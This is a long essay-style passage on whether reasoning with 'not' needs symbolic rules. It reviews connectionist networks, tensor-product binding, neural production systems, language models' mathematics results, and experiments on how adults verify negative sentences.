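Huette's networks never had to draw an inference from a negative premise. Bechtel and Abrahamsen trained a network to judge simple arguments, partly because of what Bechtel had seen while teaching logic. His students confused valid forms with similar invalid ones, and error rates of 25% were common even on straightforward tests. Some did not notice their mistakes when the teacher gave the right answer in class. The students improved with practice, often by copying out a template for each form and comparing new arguments with it. To Bechtel and Abrahamsen, this seemed more like learning to recognise patterns than acquiring rules.

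The network had 14 input units, which coded two premises and a conclusion. Each simple sentence had a unit that was on if the sentence was negated and off otherwise. The network had to name the form of the argument and say whether it was valid. One invalid argument was "if A then not C; not C; so A". After training on 384 arguments, the network was right about 84% of 192 new ones, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Bechtel and Abrahamsen note that their average students score about the same, but the network needed far more practice. Its first round of training alone took 576,000 trials, whereas even slow students need only a few hundred.

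Bechtel also trained a network to construct proofs one step at a time, with the premises, the desired conclusion and the steps so far on its input units. One proof starts from "A and B", "if A then not C" and "C or D", and has to reach "D and B". The steps are:

1. A. (From "A and B")
2. Not C. (From "if A then not C" and step 1)
3. D. (From "C or D" and step 2)
4. B. (From "A and B")
5. D and B. (From steps 3 and 4)

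Step 3 is the same inference as the one about the lost key. The network got 82% of the steps right on new examples of the 14 kinds of proof it was trained on. It got 79% right on six new kinds of proof, so it had learned something more general than the proofs in its training.

These results show that a network can learn to use negation in inference without any stored rules. However, the designers gave it a unit for "not" in each sentence and divided the arguments into sentences in advance, so it did not have to learn negation from scratch. In the first network, the code for "not both" was unrelated to the units for "not", so the network had to learn it as a separate pattern, whereas a logician would treat it as the same "not" with a wider scope.

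A network designed without rules may also acquire them in training. Istvan Berkeley and colleagues trained a network with a different kind of unit on the same arguments and examined what its ten internal units responded to. They described what they found as rules, some of them standard rules of logic and others shortcuts, such as treating an argument with "or" as valid if nothing else stood out. Bechtel and Abrahamsen object that each unit responds to several features and each feature affects several units, so the network as a whole only approximates those rules.

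### Symbols on paper

If people reason by recognising patterns, their ability to do mathematics and logic needs explaining. Rumelhart and colleagues suggest that people turn hard problems into a series of easy ones. Most people can't see the answer to 343 × 822 at a glance, but they can write one number above the other, see that 3 times 2 is 6, write down the 6, then look at the page to see what to do next. Rumelhart and colleagues call this "real symbol processing" and think it may be the main kind of symbol processing people do.

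With practice, people learn to imagine a drawing instead of making one. Rumelhart and colleagues give the example of the premises "all A are B" and "no C are B". You can draw a circle for A inside a larger one for B and a circle for C outside both, then see that no A are C. Later you may do this in your head. They think this ability comes from experience with drawings, just as mental arithmetic comes from arithmetic on paper.

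The circles express "no C are B" by keeping two regions apart, without any mark that means "not". However, as with the railway map, this works only by convention. The person has to know that separate circles mean that nothing belongs to both, rather than that the artist was unsure how to draw them.

The procedure for multiplication also works much like a production system. The page serves as working memory, a person recognises which step applies, and carrying it out changes what is on the page. The two sides disagree about how people recognise the next step. Defenders of production systems say that a rule matches the contents of memory, while Rumelhart and colleagues say that a network settles into a pattern. A record of the steps on the page would look the same in either case.

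Rumelhart and colleagues describe their ideas as "highly speculative" and say they are not tied to any particular model. They also point out that although most people get their notation from their culture, somebody had to invent it, and they allow that inventing a notation may require abstract thinking that their account does not cover.

### Are logical rules too fragile to be built in?

Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that people find logic too hard for it to be the basis of their thinking. Children under about five struggle to learn categories defined by even the simplest logical rules. Adults do better, but their success with a simple rule depends on how easy its parts are to name. Literate children can count the words in a spoken sentence, but illiterate children cannot, which suggests that even the ability to divide speech into words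 comes partly from writing. Lupyan concludes that the language of thought is a hypothesis about what human thinking ought to be like, and that it fits the evidence poorly.

Some of this evidence is less damaging than it looks. Lupyan cites Shepard and colleagues to show that "exactly one of" is difficult, but the category whose rule used this operation once was the second easiest of their six. Lupyan's examples also concern "and", "or" and "if" rather than "not" alone. A mind might have a built-in "not" and still have to learn how to combine it with "or".

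The dependence on names is harder for classicists to explain. If a rule applies to whatever fills its slots, a red circle and a shape with no name should be equally good fillers. A classicist could say that people keep nameable features in mind more easily, so the rule gets better input. That is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to test, because poor input could explain any failure.

Connectionists have their own explanation of why people are logical some of the time. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) argues that a network can behave in a way that we can describe as following rules while satisfying many soft constraints at once, each of which can be outweighed by others. Errors then need no separate explanation, because they occur when other constraints outweigh the ones that favour the logical answer.

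### Mathematics by language models

*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (Lampinen, 2026) argues that recent results in mathematics support the view that Rumelhart and colleagues put forward in 1986. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. In 2026, a language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about equations that had been open for almost 90 years and had attracted many faulty proofs. Another disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had been open for about 80 years. Both were general-purpose models, not systems designed for mathematics.

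Lampinen also compares two systems that attempted problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, a language model guided a search for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and the system reached silver-medal standard. A year later, a system that reasoned entirely in ordinary language reached gold-medal standard. The later system did better without the built-in symbolic structure, but language models had also improved in the meantime, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing Lean.

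People, by contrast, often find formal reasoning difficult. In Lampinen's first study, participants worked through examples of cyclic groups, simple algebraic structures that repeat like the hours on a clock, but then scored close to chance on questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians also publish errors. Lampinen concludes that mathematicians mainly use intuition to find a path to a proof, and that both people and language models use symbols as tools for working and checking.

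Language models' success in mathematics is strong evidence against the old claim that a system must be a classical symbol manipulator to reason at a high level. Newell and Simon had proposed that symbol manipulation was both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. But people may do mathematics differently from language models, and training may have produced something like symbols inside the networks. Tests of how language models handle "not" are more direct evidence about negation.

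### Limits of memory

Classicists can explain mistakes in logic the same way Fodor and Pylyshyn explain people's trouble with clauses inside clauses. A person may have the right rules but run out of memory, lose attention or stop too soon, just as a pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic even though it displays only eight digits.

Both sides predict that pencil and paper will help people reason, so testing this doesn't distinguish between them. Classicists say that writing relieves memory, while Rumelhart and colleagues say that it turns the problem into one that people can solve by recognising patterns. Mistakes on short problems that people can see in full are more informative. Bechtel's students confused "if A then B; A; so B" with "if A then B; B; so A" while the argument was in front of them, and some still made mistakes after writing out templates. A shortage of memory doesn't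 explain this well. A classicist could say that the students had misunderstood "if", which often suggests "only if" in everyday speech, or that they had not yet grasped what the teacher meant by "valid".

O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues offer a different reply in *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*. Designers of commercial symbolic systems try to remove limits on memory and attention, yet those systems have struggled with common sense, which people manage easily. O'Reilly and colleagues conclude that people's sensitivity to context is more than a defect in a logical system. This supports the idea that people have something besides rules, but it does not show that mistakes in logic come from a lack of rules, since a mind could have both logical rules and a separate capacity for common sense.

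O'Reilly and colleagues also concede to the classicists that people can learn logic and algebra, and can judge the grammar of a sentence that makes no sense. Earlier connectionist theories explain why context affects people so much, but not how people ignore it when they need to. O'Reilly and colleagues think different parts of the brain do these two jobs, with the prefrontal cortex closest to a symbolic system. Other researchers have tried to give networks the ability to ignore context by coding symbols as tensor products or by building production systems out of neurons.

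### Is written-out reasoning already symbolic?

A second classicist reply is that reasoning on paper, or in a language model's written working, is symbolic by any standard. The word "not" is a separate part of a written sentence, keeps its form wherever it occurs, and has a position that helps to fix its scope. If a system writes "C or D" and "not C" and then, because of their form, writes "D", it meets both of Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions for a classical architecture, provided we count the text as part of the system. Rumelhart and colleagues come close to doing so when they describe the external environment as a key extension of the mind.

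Lampinen answers that the tools are not the source of the intelligence. Using algebra software to check a result does not make a mathematician a symbolic program, and the same is true of a language model that writes equations. This argument is persuasive when the hard part is finding an idea before confirming it with symbols. It is less persuasive for the lost key, where the whole task is inference and intuition has nothing to contribute.

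The classicist can also ask how anyone learns to use the notation. To apply "not" correctly in new sentences, a learner has to respond to its position whatever the other words are. If that is what it means for a mental process to respond to structure, learning the notation requires the ability it was supposed to explain. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's networks show that a system can acquire some of this ability gradually from examples, without starting with rules. But their designers had already divided the input into sentences and marked the negations, whereas a child has to find the "not" in a stream of speech.

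Bechtel and Abrahamsen treat language as the most important external symbol system, and nearly everyone learns a language, though few people learn formal logic. Their proposal could therefore explain how people without schooling reason with "not", but not how an infant or an animal with no language represents that a toy is not in a box, if any of them can.

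## Neural networks that carry out symbolic rules

Symbols and networks may describe the same mind at two levels. On this middle position, a person who infers "B" from "A or B" and "not A" follows a symbolic rule, and neurons carry out that rule. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* favours this view and treats the language of thought as a formal description of what neural systems compute.

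Classicists can reply that this is all they wanted. If a network only carries out symbolic rules, the rules explain the thinking, and the network mainly interests people who study brains. Not all connectionists accept that role for networks. Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, distinguishes "implementational" connectionists, who build networks that process symbols in the classical way, from "eliminative" ones, who reject symbolic descriptions of the mind. A "revisionist" group hopes that networks will change our understanding of symbols without doing away with them.

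### Tensor products

Paul Smolensky's tensor products let a network record which items fill which roles. Each item and each role has a vector, a list of numbers that the network holds as the activations of its units. To put an item in a role, the network multiplies every number in the item's vector by every number in the role's. It then adds up the results for all the items.

Suppose that red is (1,0) and round is (0,1), and that the role "inside the scope of 'not'" is (1,0) and the role "outside" is (0,1). For "not red but round", red goes inside and round goes outside:

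- red × inside = [[1,0],[0,0]]
- round × outside = [[0,0],[0,1]]
- sum = [[1,0],[0,1]]

Each inner pair of brackets is one row of a grid. For "red but not round", the properties swap roles and the sum is [[0,1],[1,0]]. Adding the vectors for red and round without roles would give (1,1) for both phrases, so the network would lose the scope of "not", just as an unordered set does.

The network can also recover the parts. To recover what "not" applies to in the first grid, it multiplies the entries in each row by those of the role vector (1,0) and adds the products. The first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The result is (1,0), the vector for red.

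In this example each unit stands for one property in one role, but that isn't essential. If "inside" is (0.6,0.8) and "outside" is (0.8,−0.6), the code for "not red but round" becomes [[0.6,0.8],[0.8,−0.6]]. All four units are now active, and none belongs to a single role. Multiplying each row by (0.6,0.8) still gives exactly (1,0), because the two role vectors are at right angles.

Two roles are not enough for every description. "Not both red and round" and "neither red nor round" both put the two properties inside the scope of "not", so both give [[1,0],[1,0]], even though a blue ball fits only the first. To separate them, the network needs more specific roles that show whether the properties share one "not" or have one each. It can build these roles by multiplying simpler ones together, but the grids grow quickly. If every vector has 100 numbers, an item in a role takes 10,000 units, and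 an item in a role within another role takes a million.

Stewart and Eliasmith, in *Building Production Systems with Realistic Spiking Neurons*, avoid this growth with circular convolution, an operation that compresses the product to the length of the original vectors. For vectors of two numbers, it turns (a₀,a₁) and (b₀,b₁) into (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, a₀b₁ + a₁b₀). With the simple vectors used above, "not red but round" becomes (2,0) and "red but not round" becomes (0,2). But "not both red and round" and "red and round", which contradict each other, both become (1,1). Stewart and Eliasmith make such collisions very unlikely by using random vectors with a hundred or more numbers, but the network still recovers the parts only approximately.

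### A production system made of simple units

Touretzky and Hinton (1988), in *A Distributed Connectionist Production System*, set out to show that a network could use explicit rules like "i before e except after c", which people can learn from a single sentence and know they are applying.

The network's working memory holds triples of letters, such as (F A B), from an alphabet of 25. It represents the 15,625 possible triples with 2,000 memory units, each of which responds to 216 triples. Storing a triple turns on the 28 or so units that respond to it. When Touretzky and Hinton stored (F A B) and (F C D), all the units for both triples were on, and no other triple had more than 42% of its units on.

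Every rule has two conditions that share a variable. For example, one rule applies if memory contains (x A B) and (x C D), where x can be any letter but must be the same letter in both. The rule then adds (G x P) to memory and deletes (x R x).

Four groups of units search for a match. Two of them copy from working memory, but their units inhibit each other so strongly that each group can hold only one triple. The third group has 40 units for each rule, and the fourth has units that represent possible values of x. Compatible units excite each other, so the units for (F A B) support both the rule above and the value x = F. Competing rules inhibit each other until only one is left, so the network matches and selects in a single process.

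Touretzky and Hinton describe this process with a quantity called energy:

energy = (thresholds of the active units) − (weights between pairs of active units)

They chose the weights so that a correct match has the lowest energy. A network that always moved to a lower energy could get stuck on a near miss, such as (F A B) with (G C D), where x would have to be both F and G. Their units therefore start by switching on and off almost at random, and the randomness then falls in steps. Finally, the network raises every threshold. The units in a correct match support each other well enough to stay on, but in a near miss some of them turn off, which weakens the others until the whole pattern turns off.

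While the network is matching, gates block the connections from the rules to working memory. To fire the winning rule, the network opens the gates briefly. The rule's units then turn on the memory units for the triples it adds and turn off those for the triples it deletes. The units for x determine which letter goes into the new triple.

The network ran a loop of six rules overnight and fired more than 1,000 times without a mistake. The largest version had 17 rules. But the network lacks much of what Soar and ACT-R provide. Touretzky and Hinton assumed that only one rule would ever match correctly, so their network has no way to resolve conflicts, and it does not learn new rules. Its conditions can only check that a triple is present, so it cannot express a condition like the brick-sorter's "no brick is in the hand". Such a condition would also be unreliable, because storing some triples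 turns on many of the units for similar triples that were not stored. After they stored five very similar triples, the strongest triple that they had not stored had 86% of its units on, compared with 49% when the five were random.

The network could draw the inference about the lost key, but not in a general form. It could have a rule that if memory contains (x or coat) and (x not there), the key is in the coat. Here x could be a drawer, a shelf or anything else, but "coat" would have to be fixed, because each rule has only one variable and disjunctive syllogism needs two.

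Touretzky and Hinton admit that critics could call their network a very simple production system built in a "peculiarly inefficient" way. They hoped that later versions would find the best rule for a situation that no rule fits exactly, something ordinary production systems do badly. Their design suggests why people might apply rules one at a time. The network can evaluate many rules and many values of x at once, but it can link a rule to a value only when both are active and all other rules and values are silent. Newell had proposed that binding variables might force people to think in sequence. In this network, the limit of one rule at a time follows from how variables are represented, whereas ACT-R's designers assume it.

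### Rules in spiking neurons

Real neurons communicate in brief spikes. In Stewart and Eliasmith's system, a pattern of spikes across a group of neurons represents a vector. Stewart and Eliasmith calculate the connection weights that make one group compute a function of the vector that another represents. To represent a dog chasing a cat, the system convolves the vector for "subject" with the one for "dog", "verb" with "chases", and "object" with "cat", then adds the results.

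Suppose a rule tells the system to scold any animal that chases another. Its condition is the vector for "verb" convolved with the vector for "chases". The system selects the rule if this vector is similar enough to the current state. It fires the rule by convolving the state with another vector, which extracts the subject and combines it with "scold". If the state represents a dog chasing a cat, the result is approximately "scold dog", plus noise from the cat and the chasing. The same rule works for any animal. The system can also feed its output back in as the next state, which allows it to count from one to five.

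This way of combining vectors should also suit negation, although Stewart and Eliasmith do not discuss it in these terms. The sum of two vectors resembles both of them, but their convolution resembles neither. If the system added "not" to "in the drawer", the result would partly match any rule with the condition "in the drawer". Convolving them would avoid this false match.

Stewart and Eliasmith do provide a negated condition. If a rule should fire when A is present but not when C is present too, a second set of connections detects A and C together and cancels the rule. This has the usual weakness that the rule also fires if the system has never checked for C. They also could not see how to put variables in such conditions, which ACT-R allows.

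Their system also has no long-term store of facts, and it always picks the strongest matching rule, whereas ACT-R leaves some of the choice to chance. Checking whether two slots have the same content takes an extra step. A general rule for the lost key would need this step to confirm that the place ruled out is one of the places listed. Accuracy also falls as rules get more components. Stewart and Eliasmith see this as a useful constraint on theories of the mind and connect it with the advice that ACT-R modellers use only about seven slots.

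Others have started from ACT-R. Lebiere and Anderson (1993), in *A Connectionist Implementation of the ACT-R Production System*, stored ACT-R's facts in separate associative memories. *Dynamically Partitionable Autoassociative Networks as a Solution to the Neural Binding Problem* presents a neural version of ACT-R's symbol processing but leaves out its learning mechanisms. That omission is serious if the model is meant as evidence about people, because ACT-R's predictions about practice are among the better reasons to believe in production rules.

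### Matching human times

In *Neural Cognitive Modelling*, Stewart and Eliasmith applied a later version of their system to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The model has 150,000 spiking neurons and 19 rules. A simulation of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, selects a rule by suppressing every action except the one that best fits the current state. Some rules have conditions such as "the disk I am looking at is not the one I am trying to move". The network tests these conditions by comparing two groups of neurons, so it detects a mismatch rather than a missing item.

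On the four-disk puzzle, people who make no mistakes pause longest before moves 1, 5, 9 and 13, when they have to work out a new series of goals. The model pauses at the same points, and Stewart and Eliasmith adjusted only one parameter to fit the data. As they acknowledge, symbolic models without neurons already fit these times extremely well, so the result is weak evidence that people's rules run on this kind of network.

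The times for single steps are more informative. When Stewart and Eliasmith gave the neurons properties typical of the relevant brain areas, the system took 34 to 44 milliseconds to fire a rule that produces a fixed result, and 59 to 73 milliseconds to fire one that copies information from one area to another. ACT-R and Soar assume about 50 milliseconds for a basic step. The neural model derives roughly the same figure from biology and also predicts that copying takes longer. *Weak neuro-cognitive model* describes a less accurate neural rule system, whose times on the puzzle have the same pattern as people's but are about 20 times too short.

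*A computational account of latency impairments in problem solving by Parkinson's patients* (Simen, Polk and colleagues, 2004) models a related puzzle, the Tower of London, in which the player rearranges three coloured balls on pegs that hold one, two and three balls. People with Parkinson's disease, which kills neurons that produce dopamine, take longer than others to plan before their first move, but only on problems that need more than three moves.

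In the model, units with activations between 0 and 1 compete to choose each move. A typical rule is that if the red ball is in one position, it should go to another. The network has no central clock. If no move wins before a timer made of several units runs out, the network sets a subgoal, such as moving a ball that is in the way. This resembles an impasse in Soar. To simulate Parkinson's disease, Simen and colleagues weakened a connection inside the timer, which slowed it. Easy problems were hardly affected, since a move nearly always won before the timer ran out. Problems that needed five moves took much longer, because the timer had to run out before each subgoal was set.

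The growing delay matches the pattern in patients, and a purely symbolic model would not predict it without an added assumption about timing. However, the model does not store plans, so Simen and colleagues compared its time to solve a whole problem with people's time before their first move. They also left out problems that the model's simple strategy could not solve. The model does not explain why people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, which should also contain part of the timer, show no such delay.

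The timer offers one way for a network to use an absence. At first, "no move has won" is only a lack of activity, but after a suitable wait it becomes an active signal. Someone who has searched the drawer for long enough might similarly go from not seeing the key to believing it isn't there. In the model, though, the signal's only use is to start a search for a subgoal.

Simen, van Vugt and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an analog neural substrate for production systems*, deal with another kind of "not". In rules of the form "if A, then B and not A", "not A" is an instruction to turn A off. If A turns off before B has fully turned on, both are lost. To prevent this, they use units that excite themselves strongly, so that A resists being turned off until B is fully on. According to Simen and Polk (2010), in *A symbolic/subsymbolic interface protocol for cognitive modeling*, the strength of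 this feedback determines whether a network's components recognise patterns or act as logical rules and digital memory. Simen, van Vugt and colleagues concede that they cannot yet translate every production system into a network, and that their method of binding variables needs more work.

### Is this merely implementation?

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that networks may explain how a brain carries out classical processes. They think this is no more a theory of thinking than an account of transistors is a theory of what a program does. The explanation for why a program printed 12, for example, is in the program's instructions.

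The comparison with a computer's circuits fits Touretzky and Hinton's network well. They started with production rules and chose weights to reproduce them, and the rules correctly predicted the network's behavior more than 1,000 times in a row. Touretzky explains why the comparison fits trained networks less well. Engineers design a computer's circuits to carry out particular instructions, but training only reduces a network's errors on a task, so the result may have no exact description in symbols. In 1987, Touretzky was unimpressed by this argument because the trained networks of the time did little more than classify and transform patterns. Language models have since gone far beyond that. He also challenged eliminative connectionists to find something about the mind that can be explained with networks but not with symbols, and that challenge still stands.

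In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky answers that the exact laws of thinking hold only at the lower level, where the soft constraints operate, and that symbolic rules only approximate what people do. On this view, symbolic rules are like the ideal gas law, which describes most gases well under ordinary conditions, though explaining the departures from it requires knowing about molecules. A working computer, by contrast, follows its program exactly.

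Stewart and Eliasmith's system supports Smolensky on this point, though its designers started from symbolic rules. The way its neurons represent vectors makes it less accurate as rules become more complex, and ACT-R's rules don't describe that representation. A classicist could still treat the decline as noise in the hardware, and would be right to if it didn't affect which theory of reasoning we should accept.

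Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, object that Fodor and Pylyshyn misidentify their main disagreement with connectionists. Many connectionists were already trying to build structured representations into networks, so the main disagreement could not be about structure.

### Structure without symbolic computation

In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers argues that the disagreement is about computation. The representational hypothesis is that thoughts have sentence-like structure. Someone who thinks that Biden is president combines representations of Biden and of being president, and can reuse the first to think that Biden is from Delaware. Chalmers accepts this hypothesis and believes that most cognitive scientists do. The computational hypothesis also requires the smallest units of meaning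 to be the smallest things that mental processes operate on. The symbol for "not" would then have no inner structure that affects how it is processed, just as the shape of the letter x makes no difference in algebra. Chalmers rejects this hypothesis because, in most neural networks, patterns across many units carry meaning, while computation takes place between individual units.

The tensor-product grid for "not red but round" is structured, since a network can recover from it what "not" applies to. But the network can also change the grid without first recovering that information. Multiplying [[1,0],[0,1]] by the matrix [[0,1],[1,0]] swaps its columns and produces "red but not round" in one step. The same multiplication would work for any two properties. Chalmers argues that networks can perform many such holistic operations, and that those resembling the steps of a symbolic program are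 a tiny subset.

Chalmers therefore thinks it false, or at best misleading, to call these networks implementations. One algorithm implements another if it is a more detailed version with the same inputs and outputs, and the most interesting trained networks do not implement any symbolic algorithm in this sense. By that standard, Touretzky and Hinton's network is an implementation, at least within its limits, and a language model probably is not. Chalmers takes the success of deep learning as strong evidence for the second claim. It is good evidence about artificial networks, but people could still differ from them.

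A classicist might object that swapping the columns is a process that responds to structure, whatever the units are doing. That is true, so the network satisfies one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions. It is less clear that it satisfies the other, which requires the part that means "red" to be physically present in the whole, because when the codes for properties and roles are both spread out, no unit or group of units is the "red" part.

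### Does the brain have the right hardware?

In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini argues that evidence from neuroscience rules out a classical language of thought and supports a nonclassical one. Piccinini defines the classical version as digital symbols that a digital computing system processes. A nonclassical version would also represent things in a language-like way, but its codes and processes would not be digital. On this view, some human thoughts share some of the structure of natural language.

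Classicists usually reply that facts about neurons concern only implementation. Piccinini answers that architecture, the organised set of components that store and process representations, is a level between algorithms and hardware. An algorithm can run only on an architecture that suits it, and we learn the brain's architecture by studying brains. Piccinini avoids the popular argument that computers work in series and brains in parallel, since digital circuits also do many things in parallel.

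This seems right as a point about method, but the conclusion depends heavily on the word "digital". Being digital is not one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions, which are constituents and processes that respond to them. Graded components can also behave digitally when they are suitably connected, as the strongly self-exciting units in Simen, van Vugt and colleagues' networks do. The classical view would be excluded only if the larger patterns that carry thoughts were nondigital, as well as single neurons.

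### Telling the views apart

None of these positions comes with its own experiment on negation, but each implies something that researchers could look for.

| Position | What to expect when people reason with "not" |
|---|---|
| Mere implementation | With enough time and memory, success depends on the form of a problem and not on what it is about |
| Smolensky | Errors increase gradually as the things in a thought become more alike, even if its form stays the same |
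| Chalmers | Small variations in how the brain codes "not" affect what a person concludes |
| Piccinini | Graded changes in the neural code lead to graded changes in reasoning, without a sharp boundary between symbols |

A tensor product shows where Smolensky's prediction comes from. If red is (1,0) and round is (0,1), the grids for "not red but round" and "red but not round" have a similarity of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. If long is (1,0) and tall is (0.8,0.6), the two properties have a similarity of 0.8. "Not long but tall" becomes [[1,0.8],[0,0.6]] and "long but not tall" becomes [[0.8,1],[0.6,0]]. These grids also have a similarity of 0.8, so a little noise could turn one description into the other. People should therefore mistake the scope of "not" more often when the properties are similar.

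Classicists can also explain such mistakes by saying that people mix up similar items in memory. Touretzky and Hinton's network would support this explanation, since it follows classical rules but its memory confuses similar triples. A fairer test would keep the description on the screen and give people plenty of time. If errors still rose with similarity, the result would favor Smolensky's account.

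Testing Chalmers's and Piccinini's predictions requires recordings from the brain. Researchers would have to find the activity that codes "not" while someone thinks that the key is not in the drawer, then see whether small differences in it predict how confidently or how often the person concludes that the key is in the coat. If the differences had no effect until the activity crossed some boundary, the code would be working like a classical symbol. A steady effect with no such boundary would count against that, provided the activity coded "not" rather than how sure the person was that the key was not in the drawer.

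## How adults understand and reason with "not"

Adults could arrive at the meaning of "the key is not in the drawer" in several ways. Classicists expect them to apply "not" as an operator that takes a whole proposition and reverses its truth value. If so, people must represent "the key is in the drawer" to understand the sentence, and "not" should do the same thing to a long proposition as to a short one.

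Other views lead to different predictions. If people understand a sentence by simulating the situation it describes, they might imagine the key in the drawer and then the drawer without it. The theory of mental models holds that people list the possibilities a sentence leaves open, so a negation should be hard when it leaves many. Connectionists such as Huette expect "not" to shift the mind gradually away from one meaning and towards others, by an amount that depends on the rest of the sentence. People may also turn "not open" into "closed". Psychologists have tried to distinguish between these explanations by timing people, counting their mistakes and recording their brain activity.

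### Checking a sentence against a picture

In 1972 Herbert Clark and William Chase published an influential model of how people check sentences against pictures. Their participants saw one symbol above another, such as a star above a plus sign, and a sentence such as "the star is above the plus" or "the star isn't above the plus". They had to say as quickly as possible whether the sentence was true.

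According to the model, people turn the sentence and the picture into propositions in the same format. The picture always becomes a positive proposition. In a negative sentence, the "not" stays outside the proposition it applies to, as in "not (star above plus)". The person starts with the answer "true", switches it if the two inner propositions differ, and then switches it if the sentence has a "not". In the table, m is the extra time for a mismatch and n is the extra time for a "not".

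| Sentence | Symbol on top | Reasons to change the answer | Final answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The star is above the plus | Star | None | True | base |
| The star is above the plus | Plus | Mismatch | False | base + m |
| The star isn't above the plus | Star | "Not" | False | base + n |
| The star isn't above the plus | Plus | Mismatch and "not" | True | base + m + n |

The model explains a pattern that experimenters have found many times and that *Verifying negative sentences* (Breheny, 2020) describes. People are faster to judge a positive sentence true than false, but slower to judge a negative sentence true than false. The order would not reverse if negation simply made every judgement harder. The model also predicts that a mismatch adds the same amount of time, m, whether or not the sentence contains "not".

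Here "not" works as an operator. The original proposition stays intact, and the process checks whether a "not" is attached to it. A production system could easily run these steps, but the timing gives no special reason to think one does. In Huette and colleagues' picture-matching experiment, negation added 0.57 seconds, about eleven of the 50-millisecond steps in ACT-R and Soar. Clark and Chase's model needs only a few extra operations for "not", so if production rules carry them out, something slower, such as recalling the sentence, must take up most of the added time.

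The reversal might also have a simpler cause. When the star is on top, the words "star above plus" match the picture whether or not the sentence contains "not". If that match speeds up people's responses, they will accept the positive sentence and reject the negative one quickly. The match could also speed up the responses of a network without a separate symbol for "not".

The task also makes it easy to avoid negation. Only two arrangements are possible, so a person can turn "the star isn't above the plus" into "the plus is above the star" before looking at the picture. Tversky (1975) expected people to keep a sentence in verbal form when it appeared together with the picture. When the sentence came first, they had a reason to turn it into a mental image, since an image is quicker to compare with a picture and easier to hold in memory. Negation slows some people much as Clark and Chase's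 model predicts, while others seem to form an image from the sentence and are then little affected by the "not" when the picture appears. The response times therefore show which strategy a person chose, but other strategies may also have been available to them.

A sentence can involve negation even without the word "not". Psychology Software Tools, a company that distributes a version of the task, notes that Clark and Chase's participants processed "above" faster than "below", which suggested that people partly encode "below" as "not above".

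### Imagining what the sentence denies

Barbara Kaup and colleagues explain the extra time differently. They think people first simulate the situation that a negative sentence denies and then simulate the actual one. In one of their experiments, participants read "There was no eagle in the sky" and then saw a picture of an eagle with its wings either spread, as in flight, or folded, as on a nest. *Contrastive Verbal Guidance* (2025) gives the delay before the picture as 500 milliseconds. After that delay, people responded faster to the spread wings, even though the sentence had denied that an eagle was flying.

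If people think first of the negated situation and then of the actual one, they should respond faster to a picture of the negated situation at first, and to a picture of the actual one later. Kaup and colleagues tested this with sentences about things that are either open or closed. People responded faster to a picture of a closed door than to one of an open door when it appeared 1.5 seconds after "the door was not open", but not when it appeared after 0.75 seconds.

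The words "eagle" and "sky" might call up a flying eagle by association, whatever the rest of the sentence was, so the eagle result does not require a simulation of the whole denied situation. The door result is harder to explain this way, because "open" should not call up a closed door more strongly as time passes. But a door that is not open must be closed, whereas an eagle that is not in the sky could be almost anywhere, and the sentence does not even imply that there is an eagle.

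A simulation of only the actual situation also leaves out what is being denied. *“Not” in the brain and behavior* (Coopmans, Mai and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a child who annoys a sibling by holding a finger very close to the sibling's arm. Asked what is going on, the child says, "I'm not touching them." A picture of the scene would show only a finger near an arm. Kaup's account can avoid this problem, since it includes a simulation of the touching too. But then the child's mind has to mark which simulation is the denied one, and that marker performs much of the function of a symbol for "not".

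### When context removes the delay

People rarely say that something is not so, such as that there is no eagle in the sky, unless somebody expected it to be. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason argued that negative sentences are hard in the laboratory because experimenters present them without such an expectation. He showed people eight circles, seven of one colour and one of another. When seven were red and one was blue, people found "the blue circle is not red" easier to deal with than "a red circle is not blue". Only the first statement corrects a natural expectation, which is that the blue circle would be red like the rest.

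Ye Tian, Richard Breheny and Heather Ferguson applied the same idea to simulation in 2010. "Jane didn't cook the spaghetti" suggests that somebody wondered whether Jane had cooked it. After reading this sentence, people responded faster to a picture of cooked spaghetti. "It was Jane who didn't cook the spaghetti" suggests that somebody wondered who hadn't cooked it, and after reading it, people responded faster to a picture of uncooked spaghetti. Both sentences deny that Jane cooked the spaghetti, so the denial itself cannot explain why people start with the positive picture.

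Brain recordings also show that the delay can disappear. In 2008 Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg measured the N400, an electrical response that peaks about 0.4 seconds after a word and is larger when the word is unexpected. Words that made a sentence false produced a larger N400 than words that made it true, both in positive sentences and in useful negative ones, such as those about whether scuba diving with proper equipment is dangerous. For odd, pointless negations such as "bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous", the N400 did not differ between true and false sentences.

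These results rule out the idea that people must always represent the denied situation for half a second or more before they can apply "not". They are compatible with "not" being an operator, which could act quickly when the listener already has the relevant proposition in mind. But they do not fully explain the slower cases. Breheny points out that theories attributing the difficulty of negation to missing context have struggled to explain why true negatives take longer than false ones, since a sentence that is odd without context should be equally odd whether it is true or false.

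### Denying "and" and "or"

Short sentences such as "the door is not open" are a poor test of "not" as an operator because many of them have a ready opposite. In *The negations of conjunctions, conditionals, and disjunctions*, Khemlani, Orenes and Johnson-Laird (2014) studied how people deny statements with two parts.

This research started from the theory of mental models, which explains reasoning without rules of inference. On this theory, a person who hears "Pat entered the room and she saw Viv" builds one model, in which both things happened. To understand the denial of that sentence, the person has to find the situations in which the sentence is false. There are three: neither thing happened, only the first did, or only the second did. The easiest way to begin is to negate both parts. This gives "neither", which is a correct possibility, and many people may stop there. Those who continue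 negate one part at a time until they have all three.

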